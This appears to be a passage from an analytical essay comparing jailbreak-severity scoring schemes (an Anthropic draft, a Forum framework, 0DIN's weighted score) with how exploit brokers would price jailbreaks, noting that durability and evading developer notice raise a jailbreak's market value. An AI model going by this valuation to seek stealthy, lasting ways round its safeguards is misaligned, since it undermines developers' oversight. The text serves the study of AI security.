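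The baseline moves as other models and tools improve. Anthropic's earlier draft, published in July 2026, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would get zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring under that draft.

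Capability gain also falls if the model produces many wrong answers and an expert has to pick out the good ones, because the attacker must then supply the skill he hoped to get from the model. Anthropic uses similar reasoning to decide what Fable 5's filters should block. The filters target searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, while Anthropic generally wants to allow searches that those models could do as well.

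These judgments concern *b* and *C* in the formula. A buyer should pay less when the score for capability gain is low, just as a broker offers less for another exploit when it already has some in stock.

Ease of discovery raises a jailbreak's rating but would lower its price. The Forum's framework gives three points for discovery to a jailbreak that anyone can look up, because a developer has to worry more about it, but a broker would pay nothing for it. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work gets zero points for discovery, but its scarcity would make it expensive. If both had top scores in the other three components, they would total 12 and 9, and only the one with 9 would be worth buying.

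Pesoli and colleagues note that buyers pay the most for exploits that are reliable and stealthy and need no action by the victim. Ease of deployment overlaps with some of these qualities. But none of the Forum's four components measures how long a jailbreak will last or whether the developer will notice it, and both greatly affect its value to a buyer. Anthropic's draft comes closer because it lets raters raise the level of a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon.

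The Forum's four scores don't depend on how many people use the model. Anthropic's draft has a component for breadth, but it counts the tasks, targets and types of attack that one technique works on. Popularity is only a possible reason to raise a rating afterwards, when a jailbreak has produced something especially dangerous, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software. The popularity that matters then is that of the software under attack, so a jailbreak of an obscure model could qualify if it found a zero-day in Windows. ChatGPT's popularity would not raise the rating of a jailbreak that produced nothing new.

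0DIN uses a different score that does reward a kind of reach. In the example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the share of AI companies affected counts for 25 percent of the score, the share of models affected for 15 percent, the share of subjects covered for 30 percent, and the quality of the answers for 30 percent. A jailbreak would score 6.95 out of 10 if it affected three of five companies and seven of ten models, covered two of three subjects, and averaged 80 percent for quality.

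A perfect universal jailbreak of a single model would score 6.65 on the same scale. The number of users wouldn't change the score, because 0DIN counts companies and models instead of people. That makes sense for a jailbreak, since one that works on several models still works on the others after a developer fixes one. It makes less sense for prompt injection, which *Quantifying the Unruly*, the 0DIN post that introduced the score, treats as another name for jailbreaking.
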